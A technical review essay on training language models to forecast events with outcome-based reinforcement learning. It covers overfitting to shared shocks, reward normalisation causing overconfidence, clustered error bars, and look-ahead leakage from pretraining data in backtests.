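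A tilt towards Yes or No is also probably easier to learn. Xu and colleagues note that rewards based only on outcomes give weak guidance about intermediate actions, such as which searches to run, and that some training set-ups may encourage forecasts that follow the base rate, the overall frequency of Yes. The model gets one reward for the entire rollout, and the simplest way to change that reward is to change the final forecast. In a data set where 27 per cent of questions resolve Yes, a model that always answers 0.27 gets a Brier score of 0.197 without reading any articles, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.50 (lower is better). This habit carries over to new questions only if the share of Yes answers stays the same.

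### When one training question gives away another

Date filters control what is in the prompt, but not what earlier training updates have put into the weights. Paleka and colleagues argue that after a model trains on a series of events, its weights contain information about them when it forecasts the next one. Their example is a question about who will win an election, followed by one about who will win the primaries.

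Suppose a training question asks, as of 20 April, whether Arland's opposition will win the May election, and it resolves Yes. The next question asks, as of 20 March, whether the central bank will cut its rate. Its prompt contains no news from after 20 March, but the previous update has made the model more likely to expect an opposition victory. If the model predicts a rate cut because it assumes that victory, and the prediction is rewarded, the optimiser reinforces the whole chain of reasoning, even though the model recalled the victory from the earlier question.

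Sorting the questions by date only partly solves the problem, as Paleka and colleagues explain. If the trainer sorts by resolution date, the model has learned only from earlier events when it forecasts later ones, but it practises forecasting over shorter horizons than the dates suggest. The rate question has an as-of date of 20 March and resolves on 11 June. By the time the model reaches it, earlier updates have covered events up to early June, so the apparent 83-day forecast may span only one or two days. Sorting by as-of date is no better, because the model learns a June outcome from the 20 March question before it reaches a question dated 21 March.

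No one has measured how much information leaks this way. In a note added to the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) regrets not having separated training and validation questions in time, but adds that in later experience the separation has not affected results. This is some evidence against a large effect, though the note gives no figures, and two periods close together may share their biggest shocks.

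Training leaks future information most directly through a question's own outcome. When Turtel and colleagues trained on Polymarket questions in 2025, they used each question once, in chronological order. They report that repeated passes lead to severe overfitting, because the model "learns the future". On the first pass, the model forecasts each question before it has been rewarded on it, so that question's outcome cannot help. By the second pass, training has already moved the weights towards the outcome, and the model earns reward by recalling it. Turtel and colleagues publish no figures showing how severe the overfitting was.

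When questions overlap, a single pass over the data also protects against overfitting less than it seems to. If a data set has 200 questions about one election, one pass trains the model on that election 200 times.

Other work suggests that repeated passes do not always do serious harm. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a small language model for 16 passes to predict the results of a gene-editing experiment. On genes left out of training, its stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of only 0.036, and the checkpoint with the best validation reward came from the fifteenth pass. But the test genes came from the same experiment on the same cell line, so the test would not have revealed a bias that affected the training and test genes alike.

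*AlphaBet* probably used repeated passes over its training tasks as well. Ye and colleagues describe a run of 120 steps, with 128 tasks in each batch of rollouts, drawn from 3,965 tasks. That is nearly four passes if a step is one batch, or about two if it is one weight update. Since most events appear on several dates, the model would have trained on each event between 7 and 15 times. It still improved on events from later months, so anything it learned that was specific to the training events did not outweigh what generalized.

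### How much can one bit teach?

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit of information, and extra rollouts or passes don't add to it. To memorise the answer, the model must link that bit to the details of that particular question, and a few small updates may not be enough to do this.

The limit on memorising single events hardly restricts a broad tilt, because a tilt takes much less information to store. In the coin model, recording the outcomes of a thousand questions takes about 918 bits, and each outcome must be attached to its own question. Recording how the coin landed takes one bit, which applies to all thousand questions, and the updates from those questions push the model the same way on average.

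A tilt also improves the score much less than memorising the answers does. Recalling every outcome would lower the Brier score from 0.250 to 0, while knowing the coin lowers it only to 0.222. With one pass and small updates, the tilt is easier to learn. With more passes, memorising individual answers becomes more feasible.

### Does the noise average out?

The best reason to doubt that forecasting needs special treatment is that training methods already cope with a lot of noise. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and a typo in the text can penalize an excellent prediction. Trainers handle this by starting with large updates and gradually making them smaller, so that the late updates average over many examples and the errors cancel. On this view, an unlucky election result is the same kind of noise as a typo, and the same method should handle it.

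The analogy works for independent noise. Suppose the size of the update falls as 1/t, where t is the number of outcomes so far:

new forecast = old forecast + (outcome − old forecast)/t.

The forecast is then exactly the average of all outcomes to date. If the outcomes are independent, this average settles on the true probability. In the coin model, it settles on 2/3 or 1/3, depending on the toss. A falling learning rate removes the jitter around that value, so the forecast stays more steadily at the wrong answer. Averaging cancels typing errors because authors make them separately, but it doesn't cancel the effect of an election that changes a thousand outcomes at once.

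Even independent noise can be hard to learn from. Levy tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version rewarded the model according to how close it came to the correct answer. In another, Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance and replaced it with 100 or 0 by tossing a coin weighted to that chance. This imitates forecasting, where the trainer knows what happened but not how likely it was. A third version rewarded only the correct format.

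The model got about 75 per cent of problems right when trained with the true answers, and about 67.5 per cent with only the format reward. When trained on coin tosses, it got about 65 per cent after 512 examples, so in most runs the coin tosses did more harm than good. The result also depended on luck. One early coin-toss run finished close to the model trained with the true answers, and another finished close to the one trained with only the format reward.

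Levy concludes that a model can probably learn probabilities from outcomes, but that it learns orders of magnitude faster from true probabilities. This fits the theory for independent noise, because each problem had its own toss, so the tosses should average out over more examples. A variant in which all the problems share one toss would directly test the effect of a common shock.

Noise can also prevent learning altogether. In another of Levy's experiments, models trained on resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus ended up giving a probability of 50 per cent for every question. At this small scale, the models seem to have learned too little from the outcomes to gain any skill, rather than learning a bias from a shared shock. Levy now regrets dividing each advantage by a standard deviation in these runs and believes that it weakened the results.

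### Overconfidence with a different cause

The original GRPO algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can also produce a fault that is easy to mistake for overfitting to a shock. The division gives every group of rollouts a similar influence, which suits mathematics problems, but it changes which forecast training favors.

The four Arland rollouts from earlier, with a true probability of 0.70, show how.

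| Forecast | Expected advantage, no division | Expected advantage, with division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.005 | +0.33 |
| 0.70 | +0.035 | +0.31 |
| 0.60 | +0.025 | +0.09 |
| 0.40 | −0.055 | −0.73 |

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards moves the highest expected advantage from the correct forecast to 0.90. The four forecasts mostly lean towards Yes, so their penalties differ more when the answer is No. The standard deviation of their rewards is therefore 0.24 if the answer is No and 0.13 if it is Yes. Division enlarges the advantages nearly eightfold in the Yes case but only about fourfold in the No case. The penalty for overconfidence applies when the answer is No, so it gets too little weight.

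*AlphaBet* (Ye et al.) proves a general version of this. For large groups of rollouts working from the same evidence, the update targets altered probabilities instead of the true ones. Each outcome's true probability is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. For a model that gives the four Arland forecasts equally often, the target moves from 0.70 to about 0.81. Bereket and Leskovec describe how, as the forecasts rise, the difference between the two standard deviations grows and pushes the target still higher.

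The effect also appeared without a common shock, in an artificial data set of 10,000 questions. The questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own fixed chance of Yes, and every outcome was drawn independently. With division, the model ended up giving the lowest allowed probability, 0.01, to every category with a true chance below one half, and the highest, 0.99, to every category above it. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.239 with division and 0.002 without. In the gene-editing experiment, the gap was 0.292 with division and 0.036 without.

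The same pattern appears on real forecasting questions. In the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, the model trained with division put 39.3 per cent of its forecasts below 0.10 or above 0.90, compared with 7.9 per cent for the model trained without it. In one case the model reasoned that an event was very unlikely and then gave it a probability of exactly zero. Ye and colleagues compared pairs of runs that differed only in the division. With a logarithmic reward, division raised the Brier score from 0.687 to 0.779 (on a multi-option scale from 0 to 2) but did not significantly change how often the model favoured the right outcome. Their proof also allows for division to flatten a forecast or shift probability from one option to another, depending on the spread of rewards.

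The extreme forecasts in the study by Turtel and colleagues came from a model that had seen each question only once, with the division switched on. Repeated passes through the data therefore cannot explain them, although Lee and colleagues cite the study when warning that training on outcomes can drive forecasts towards 0 or 1 after enough passes.

The simplest way to tell the two faults apart is to retrain without the division, which should remove the overconfidence it caused but leave any bias from a common shock. A model that has learned a shock is well calibrated on the training period and goes wrong elsewhere, whereas division makes a model overconfident even on the questions it trained on. Division also pushes forecasts away from one half, while a shock moves forecasts on related questions towards the outcome it favoured, whichever side of one half they started on. Adding independent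 events to the training data weakens the bias from a shock but does not correct the effect of division.

The two faults can also compound each other. In the coin model, an honest forecaster predicts exactly 1/2, where division favours neither side. Once the shared toss has pulled the forecast towards 2/3, division can push it to 0.99, as it did in Bereket and Leskovec's artificial data. The model would then get a Brier score of 0.327 if the coin landed the same way again and 0.653 if it did not, or 0.490 on average. Removing the division would lower the average to 0.278, which is still worse than the honest forecaster's 0.250.

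## How many independent events stand behind the published gains?

Most published results for trained forecasters give the number of questions but not the number of events. Ye and colleagues give both for *AlphaBet*, which learned from 1,028 events and was tested on 230 in its main test. The other exception is Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public training recipe whose data set contains 5,232 questions but only 869 events. A football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid supplies three of those questions, one for each team winning and one for a tie, and a few events supply more than a hundred each.

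| Forecaster | Training questions | Distinct training events | Training period | Test questions relative to training | Test size | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 10,000 from Polymarket, 100,000 generated | Not stated | Not stated | Forecast dates follow the last training resolution | 1,265 questions | Normal approximation, no clustering mentioned |
| Thinking Machines (Mantic) | About 10,000 | Not stated | August 2024 to December 2025 | Test quarter lies inside the training period | One quarterly tournament | None given |
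| *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* | 52,183 from news, 2,000 from Metaculus | Not stated | January 2024 to April 2025 | Next four months | 302 questions | Not described |
| Ye and colleagues | 3,965 tasks | 1,028 | August 2025 to February 2026 | Next three months | 230 events, 797 forecasts | Bootstrap over events |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 | Not stated | Not stated | Resolutions follow training, but forecast periods can overlap | 265 questions | None given |
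| Thinking Machines (recipe) | 1,024, sampled from 3,587 | At most 613 | Closed before 20 October 2025 | Events first observed on or after that date | 256 questions, at most 207 events | None given |

Even when a paper states how many events it used, that number is only an upper limit on how many were independent. If forecast errors on different events have an average correlation of 0.01, the 1,028 events behind *AlphaBet* provide about as much information as 91 independent events.

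### Gains on later questions

In the largest test, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model and combined seven of its forecasts for each of 1,265 Polymarket questions. The combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the model before training, 0.202 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and 0.151 for the market price. Every test forecast is dated after the last training question resolved, so the model could not have learned a test outcome from a training question.

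Most of that gain came from the first 10,000 questions. A model trained on those alone scored 0.199. Adding 100,000 generated questions and combining seven forecasts improved the score by only another 0.009. This improvement may be small because the generated questions covered few new events, or because the model had already learned most of what it could.

Turtel and colleagues also simulated buying one share per test question, betting for the event if the model's probability was above the market price and against it if below. The trained model made a profit of $52 and o1 made $39. A winning share pays $1, so the gap equals the payout on 13 of the 1,265 shares, and a single event with a dozen markets could account for it.

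*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* does more to vary its questions. Its 52,183 news questions ask for short answers, usually the name of a person or place. Each comes from a different article, but articles from different outlets can still report the same election. The 302 test questions come from five other outlets, which guards against rewarding a model that has merely learned one newspaper's habits, but both sets of outlets cover the same world events.

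In that project, accuracy and Brier scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model used in the comparison, kept improving as the training set grew. If the added questions had only repeated the same few events, the gains should have levelled off. The final training run made five passes over the data and still improved forecasts for later months. The project found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order, although it reports no figures for this comparison. These results suggest that outcomes learned during training do less damage than Turtel and colleagues feared when they limited training to a single pass.

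The Thinking Machines recipe produced gains with far less data. Its score is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Over 128 training steps, Qwen3.8-27B's score on the validation questions rose from 0.800 to 0.829. Always answering with the training set's share of Yes outcomes would have scored 0.771. The model's score fell from 0.826 at step 64 to 0.807 at step 96, then recovered to 0.829 by step 112. That drop was about two-thirds as large as the total gain from training. The validation questions stayed the same throughout, so the drop came from changes in the model and randomness in its answers.

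The smallest margin in the table is in Afifi and colleagues' paper, where the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.256. Summed over 265 questions, that lead is about half a point. If the two models' forecasts differed by 0.30 on some question, a different outcome on that question alone would have changed the difference between their totals by 0.60. Always answering 0.50 would have scored 0.250 and beaten both models. The market price, which the models could not see, scored 0.189.

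Afifi and colleagues selected questions on which the crowd was unsure, so low scores were hard to achieve. The effects of training are also clearer in two other measures than in the comparison with Opus. The trained model submitted forecasts for nearly all questions, up from 79 per cent before training, and the average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

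The test questions all resolve after the training questions, but the as-of dates fall 7 to 90 days before resolution. A test forecast can therefore start before the last training outcomes were known, and one shock can affect both sets. The risk is greater because about a third of the training questions concern cryptocurrency or finance, where a single market movement can settle many questions at once.

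Levy used 512 Polymarket questions in the thesis experiments that beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the last 128 as the validation set. The reward was closeness to the market price, so the result is weak evidence about learning from outcomes. Later training runs with a much larger model did use outcomes and were tested on 100 random questions from the Metaculus AI benchmark for spring 2026. If scores vary as much as they did in the test by Turtel and colleagues, an average over 100 independent questions has a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±0.044, which is larger than the entire gain Turtel and colleagues reported from training.

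### A test quarter inside the training period

Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and tested it on the Metaculus AI Benchmark for the second quarter of 2025. According to the Thinking Machines post, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. On this logarithmic scale, always answering 0.50 gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. The increase means that the model's geometric mean probability for the actual outcome rose from 0.65 to 0.69.

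The training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, and the test quarter falls in the middle of that period. Mantic describes the test questions as unseen, and all the models compared had knowledge cutoffs before the tournament began. The post does not mention removing training questions that overlapped with the test quarter or came after it.

As in the Arland example, training can carry an outcome from one question to another through the model's weights. Prompts written after the test quarter can also reveal test outcomes. Suppose a test question asks, as of April 2025, whether a finance minister will resign by June, and a training question from September asks whether the minister's successor will raise taxes. The September prompt reveals the resignation, and the model may learn to expect it if it restates that fact in reasoning that earns a high reward. Training questions from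 the test quarter also reward the model for any general lean in its forecasts that happened to suit that quarter.

Mantic also trained a version without the research summaries and forecasting tools, and it gained only about 3 points, against 7 for the full version. This version had only question texts and outcomes to learn from, so if remembered outcomes were the main cause of the improvement, the two gains should have been closer. But the research summaries are the richest source of later facts, so removing them took away a possible leak as well as useful evidence.

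The trained model also received 40 per cent of the weight in the best five-forecast ensemble, because it was accurate and its forecasts differed from those of other leading models. This pattern could come from independent skill or from information about the test quarter that the other models lacked.

Repeating the training with only questions that resolved before April 2025 would show whether the overlap contributed much to the gain. About eight months of data would remain, and if the gain stayed near 7 points, the overlap had contributed little. Mantic's success in live competitions does not settle this question, because those forecasts came from models without this training.

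### Four forecasts of the same event

*AlphaBet* reports the most informative experiment on what extra rows of data contribute. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search dated news and forecast each event on several dates. On the main test, the model's multi-option Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and the share of its forecasts that favoured the right outcome rose from 41.6 to 50.5 per cent.

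A comparison copy of the model, trained on the same 1,028 events but with only one forecast date each, spread evenly over early, middle and late dates, scored 0.668. The extra 2,937 tasks added no new outcomes but improved the score by 0.042. The advantage was largest for forecasts made more than 14 days before resolution, at 0.072, and shrank to 0.017 within the last three days.

This is consistent with the calculation that repeated forecasts add little independent information, because that calculation concerns how much the outcomes reveal about the chances of events. A new date still gives the model different news to find and weigh, so the model can learn research skills even when the outcome is the same. The run with one date per event also had fewer prompts. If both runs took the same number of steps, it repeated each prompt nearly four times as often, which may have encouraged memorisation.

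Ye and colleagues then tested the search for evidence separately from the forecast. They collected the articles that the model found before and after training, and had other models forecast from each collection alone. With the articles found after training, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.011 better and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.012 better. The training had not changed either model, so a bias in the trained model's probabilities cannot explain their improvement. Better searching is therefore the best-supported example of a skill that carried over to later events.

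It accounts for a small part of the gain, though. When the trained and untrained models read identical articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. With no articles, it scored 0.035 better. That 0.035 cannot come from reading evidence, so it must reflect the probabilities the model gives when it has only the question. Training may have taught it more accurate base rates. A bias towards the outcomes of late 2025 would also improve the score without articles, provided that the bias still suited the spring of 2026.

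*AlphaBet* also improved from 0.612 to 0.528 on FutureX, a separate benchmark of recent events. FutureX adds 343 events and a different style of question, but it covers the same period as the other test, March to May 2026.

### Error bars for clustered questions

An ordinary standard error treats every question as a separate piece of evidence. The tester subtracts the average score from each question's score, squares the deviations, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions. A clustered standard error changes the order of the steps by adding the deviations within each event before squaring:

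clustered standard error = (1/n) · √[Σⱼ (sum of deviations in event j)²].

Suppose four questions come from two events, with both scores from one event 0.2 above average and both from the other 0.2 below. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of √0.16 / 4 = 0.10, while the clustered formula gives √(0.4² + 0.4²) / 4 = 0.14. The clustered formula adds the deviations within each event before squaring, so those in the same direction increase the standard error and those in opposite directions offset each other.

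A cluster bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling. For *AlphaBet*, it draws 230 events at random from the 230 in the test, allowing repeats, and keeps every forecast for each event drawn. It then computes the average score, and repeats the process thousands of times. For the trained model, the middle 95 per cent of these averages gives an interval from 0.574 to 0.677. If scores on the same event have a correlation of 0.9, treating all 797 forecasts as independent would have shrunk the margin of error from about ±0.05 to ±0.03.

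Both methods understate the uncertainty when there are few clusters. The observed clusters lie closer to their own average than to the true one, so the estimated variance is, on average, only (K − 1)/K of the correct value for K clusters of equal size. The estimate also varies widely from sample to sample because it is calculated from only K cluster averages, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 does not correct for this. If cluster averages follow a normal distribution, these two errors together determine how often a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true value.

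*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the actual coverage of cluster bootstraps on two benchmarks outside forecasting, one of school mathematics problems generated from templates and one of programming tasks taken from code repositories. The measurements are close to the calculation.

| Clusters in the sample | Calculated coverage of a "95%" interval | Coverage measured by Qiu |
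|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93% | 93% (templates) |
| 10 | 90% | 85% (templates) |
| 8 | 89% | 91% (repositories) |
| 4 | 81% | 82% (repositories) |
| 2 | 60% | 53% (repositories) |
| 1 | 0% | 0% (repositories) |

With one cluster, every resample is the same cluster again, so the method finds no variation between clusters at all.

*AlphaBet*'s 230 events are enough to avoid this problem as long as they are independent. The bootstrap cannot account for a shock that affects the whole spring of 2026. If scores on different events had an average correlation of 0.01, the 230 events would provide only as much information as about 70 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 0.53 to 0.72.

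Qiu found that estimating the correlation from other data partly solves the problem. Qiu calculated a design effect from a pilot sample and widened ordinary intervals by it, which restored coverage for the simplest accuracy measure to 93–98 per cent, even on samples from very few sources. Someone testing a forecasting model could likewise estimate the correlation within events from older question sets.

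### One published interval, recomputed

Turtel and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 0.178 to 0.203 for their score of 0.190. To illustrate how clustering could affect that interval, suppose the 1,265 questions came from 115 events with 11 questions each. The number of events and the number of questions per event are hypothetical. Here ρ is the correlation between the scores of two questions from the same event, which may be lower than the correlation between their forecast errors.

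| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Questions worth | Interval for the Brier score | Lead over o1 significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as published) | 1.0 | 1,265 | 0.178 to 0.203 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 843 | 0.175 to 0.206 | Depends on the exact p-value |
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 633 | 0.173 to 0.208 | No |
| 0.30 | 4.0 | 316 | 0.166 to 0.216 | No |

The last column applies the same design effect to the differences between the two models' scores. The published p-value for the lead over o1 is between 0.01 and 0.05, so the lead is between 1.96 and 2.58 standard errors. Any design effect above (2.58 / 1.96)² = 1.73 would mean the lead is not significant at the 5% level. With 11 questions per event, the design effect reaches 1.73 when the score differences within an event have a correlation of about 0.07.

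The evidence that training helped on these questions is much stronger than the evidence that the trained model beat o1. The improvement over the untrained model has a p-value below 0.001, so it is at least 3.29 standard errors and would remain statistically significant with any design effect up to 2.8.

The true correlation could well be small. Turtel and colleagues quote test questions about an Apple product launch, the temperature in London and a Southampton football match, and no plausible event links them. But all three concern dates between 16 and 25 February. The London question asks whether the day's highest temperature will fall between 37 and 38°F, and similar questions could easily be written about neighbouring ranges. The test set is public, so anyone could group its questions by event and replace the assumed correlations with measured ones.

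### Has anyone tested more than one period?

No published study appears to have trained a forecaster on one period and tested it on several others chosen because their conditions differed. Levy's coin-toss experiment is the closest artificial equivalent. When Levy redrew the tosses and retrained, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points across runs. But each problem in that experiment had its own toss, and the outcomes of real events can't be redrawn.

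The closest evidence from real events is the monthly breakdown in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. The trained models consistently beat their original versions from May to August 2025, while the accuracy of all the models tested gradually declined. The researchers expected this decline because later months are further past the end of the models' knowledge. If the trained models' advantage also shrank in months further from the training period, that would suggest that some of it was specific to that period. The monthly samples are too small to show this reliably. August has 47 questions, so an accuracy of about 30 per cent would have a margin of error of ±13 points even if the questions were independent.

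Ye and colleagues tested the same training method under harder conditions. They applied it to GLM-4.5-Air and evaluated the trained model on events from March to May 2026. Its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the main test. This worsening could be chance, since the intervals overlap. Ye and colleagues also suggest a possible cause unrelated to the period the events came from. The method trains a model on articles selected in advance, and when the trained model had to find its own articles, it searched and read less than the untrained model.

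Together, the studies cover several periods. Five of the projects in the table tested on questions that resolved later than their training questions, and in all five the model did better than it had before training. If training had taught these models only the result of a fair coin toss, and each test period depended on a new toss, the chance of five improvements would be 1 in 32. Pure overfitting to shocks is therefore a poor explanation of the published gains.

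However, this calculation exaggerates the strength of the evidence. Most of these tests begin soon after training ends, when a government elected during the training period is probably still in office and a market trend may still be running, so the test results may depend on the same events as the training results. Researchers also have little reason to publish a forecaster that got worse. Finally, a real gain in skill can hide a harmful bias. If better research improves the Brier score by 0.05 and the learned bias worsens it by 0.028 on average, the published result is still a gain.

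One could measure this overfitting directly by training copies of one model on different periods, with the same number of questions for each, and testing every copy on held-out events from all the periods. General forecasting skills would help a copy in every period, but overfitting to its own period's shocks would give it an advantage only in that period.

Live forecasting adds new periods with no risk that the outcomes are already known, but it adds them slowly. According to *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, most claims that AI systems match the best human forecasters come from backtests, and large live tests have not reliably reproduced those results. Professional forecasters beat the AI systems by a large margin in each of four quarterly live tournaments run by Metaculus.

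## How does knowledge from pretraining inflate backtest scores?

Backtest questions are about events that journalists and analysts have already covered, and some of that coverage may be in the model's training data. The model can then score well by remembering how the events turned out.

### How an outcome enters the weights without the question

Suppose a model has a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2026, and a tester asks it to forecast, as of 20 March, whether Arland's central bank will cut its rate by the end of June. The training data may not contain that question, but they include a July article about cheaper mortgages, an interview with the new finance minister and a company report that mentions a rate of 3.75 per cent. All three date from after 20 March and reflect the opposition's win and the bank's rate cut. Training on such text shifts the model's forecast towards a cut, and telling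 the model to forecast "as of 20 March" does not undo that shift.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, trace this look-ahead leakage to events after the as-of date that both settle the question and shape what people write before the model's training cutoff. A tester who searches the training data for copies of the test question, as is common with ordinary benchmarks, may therefore find none even though the model has learned the outcome.

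Leaked information can help a model even when it doesn't include the answer. A model that has memorised the June rate cut has an advantage over a forecaster working in March. So does a model that has memorised only the opposition's victory, because that victory is evidence for a cut.

### Half the signal gives three quarters of the gain

Let h be the honest forecast, which is the one the model would make from legitimate information alone, and let y be the outcome. Zhang and Stadie assume that leakage pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way from h towards y:

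p = (1 − w)h + wy.

Subtracting y from both sides gives p − y = (1 − w)(h − y), so the Brier score falls from (h − y)² to (1 − w)²(h − y)². The saving is

(h − y)² − (1 − w)²(h − y)² = w(2 − w) · (h − y)².

A model that moves halfway from its honest forecast to the actual outcome therefore lowers its Brier score by 0.5 × 1.5 = 75 per cent. The numbers below are for an honest forecast of 0.70 on the Arland question.

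| Pull w | Forecast, Yes | Brier, Yes | Forecast, No | Brier, No | Share of honest score saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.70 | 0.490 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.073 | 0.63 | 0.397 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.044 | 0.49 | 0.240 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.023 | 0.35 | 0.123 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 100% |

Even slight knowledge of the outcomes from pretraining can inflate a backtest score. The Brier score squares the error, so a forecast's first move towards the outcome improves the score more than later moves of the same size. Moving every forecast just 6 per cent of the way towards its outcome would improve the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190, as much as training did in Turtel and colleagues' study.

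The formula applies only to the Brier score. Leakage can remove an even larger share of the penalty under the logarithmic score when the outcome was a shock. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.01 scores −4.61. A pull of one half raises that probability to 0.505 and the score to −0.68, which reduces the penalty by 85 per cent.

The formula also assumes that leaked information never misleads the model. But a model might pick up a false report that the bank had postponed its decision, which would make its forecast worse.

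### Why scores before and after the cutoff cannot separate leakage from knowledge

Testers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its knowledge cutoff. A model that does better on the earlier questions may remember the outcomes, but it also has a legitimate advantage on them because its background knowledge is more current. For example, a model with a cutoff in August 2026 has up-to-date background for a forecast about September, but much of that background is stale by the following spring. Zhang and Stadie call this advantage recency. Recency and leakage both depend on how far a question lies from the cutoff, so the comparison can't separate them.

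Zhang and Stadie prove that no quantity of backtest scores can separate a model's forecasting skill from the effect of leakage. If a model's average Brier score on the earlier questions is 0.15, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.15, which would mean leakage had no effect, to 1, the worst possible score. The inflation could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.85. The upper end is implausible, but ruling it out takes information from outside the backtest. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, because the earlier questions may have been harder and leakage may have made up the difference.

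Zhang and Stadie applied the comparison to five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. They split each model's questions at the median resolution date and compared its Brier score with the crowd's on each half. Four of the five models did better relative to the crowd on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. A tester would have flagged all four for remembering outcomes that, according to their developers, came after their training data ended.

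The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and so the shortest run of questions. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that run, from March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. They took this as evidence that the stated cutoffs are accurate and that the gaps came from recency.

The evidence for the cutoffs is weaker than that. If GPT-5's training data ran past its stated cutoff of September 2024 into early 2025, leakage would have inflated its scores on its earliest questions, and restricting the test to 2026 would also have removed those questions. Still, leakage could explain all four gaps only if four stated cutoffs were wrong by more than a month, so recency is the simpler explanation.

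### Two outside references

One remedy is to look for a sudden jump in the model's error at the training cutoff, a method economists call regression discontinuity. Background knowledge should go stale gradually, but memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If performance without leakage would change smoothly through that date, any jump is due to leakage.

The jump measures leakage only for questions that resolved just before the cutoff, and it can be too small. The training data contains little about events from its last weeks, and some events just after the cutoff, such as an election with one-sided polls, are practically settled before it. Estimating leakage for the whole backtest also requires an assumption about how well the model would have forecast earlier questions without leakage, and this assumption failed on the programming data that Zhang and Stadie examined.

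The other remedy, difference-in-differences, compares the suspect model with a clean one whose cutoff precedes all the questions. Suppose the suspect's Brier score worsens from 0.15 on questions before its cutoff to 0.20 on questions after it, while the clean model's worsens from 0.19 to 0.22 on the same two sets of questions. The clean model had no memorized answers to lose, so its increase of 0.03 measures the effect of recency. The suspect's score rose by 0.05, so the remaining 0.02 is leakage. Adding that to the suspect's score on the earlier questions gives a corrected score of 0.17.

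The clean model can be better or worse than the suspect overall, but without leakage, both models' performance must change by the same amount between the two periods. This condition is hard to meet, because a model old enough to be clean may also be too weak to benefit much from recent knowledge. Its scores then change too little, and the method wrongly counts the suspect's benefit from recent knowledge as leakage.

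### Planting outcomes in a model

Zhang and Stadie tested the methods by creating leakage themselves. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on the same 95 million tokens of text, mixed with invented news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The first copy's documents stated the outcomes, and the second copy trained on the same documents with the outcomes removed. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents and trained both copies with ordinary text prediction, without rewards.

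One document stating a question's outcome improved the Brier score on that question by about 0.01, sixteen documents improved it by about 0.04, and sixty-four by 0.063. On questions with no documents, the two copies scored about the same. Because the number of documents per question was random, the experiment shows that text about an outcome can cause better scores on past questions.

The jump method also detected the planted leakage. Around the date where the documents stopped, the copy trained with outcomes had a jump of 0.052, compared with 0.012 for the clean copy and −0.014 at a false date 120 days earlier. But the true average gain across the 988 questions was 0.024, so the jump overstated the inflation by a factor of about two.

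Part of the difference came from a learned bias. In the documents, 83 per cent of outcomes were No, and the copy trained on them began to lean towards No on questions in general. On 543 later questions that none of the documents covered, its average probability of Yes was 0.097 lower than the clean copy's. The bias hardly affected scores on the earlier questions, where about 18 per cent of outcomes were Yes, but it made the Brier score worse by 0.028 on the later questions, where 35.5 per cent were Yes.

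This result is relevant to overfitting to common shocks because it shows that a model can learn a general bias from one period's outcomes and carry it into a later period, where it makes forecasts worse. However, the high share of No answers came from the mix of questions, not from a common shock, and the model learned from text instead of rewards. Zhang and Stadie also warn that giving a model so many similar documents probably exaggerates the effect.

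### What the methods found in frontier models

Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in most of the leading models they examined. They found no significant jump at the stated cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, using two models with later cutoffs for comparison.

They also compared five models with GPT-5, the clean reference, which they chose by matching its performance over time to that of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model they most suspected of leakage. The five models' raw scores suggested leakage, but after the correction no estimate was significantly above zero. Replacing GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo raised the estimate for Qwen to 0.055, as the theory predicts when the reference is too weak. The comparison used a boundary of July 2025, and Qwen's training data may cover both sides of it, so the comparison would have missed leakage that was equal on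 both sides.

These null results do not rule out leakage. The smallest effects that the two tests could reliably detect ranged from 0.046 to 0.111, depending on the model. Turtel and colleagues reported a total training gain of 0.025, so both tests would probably have missed leakage of that size.

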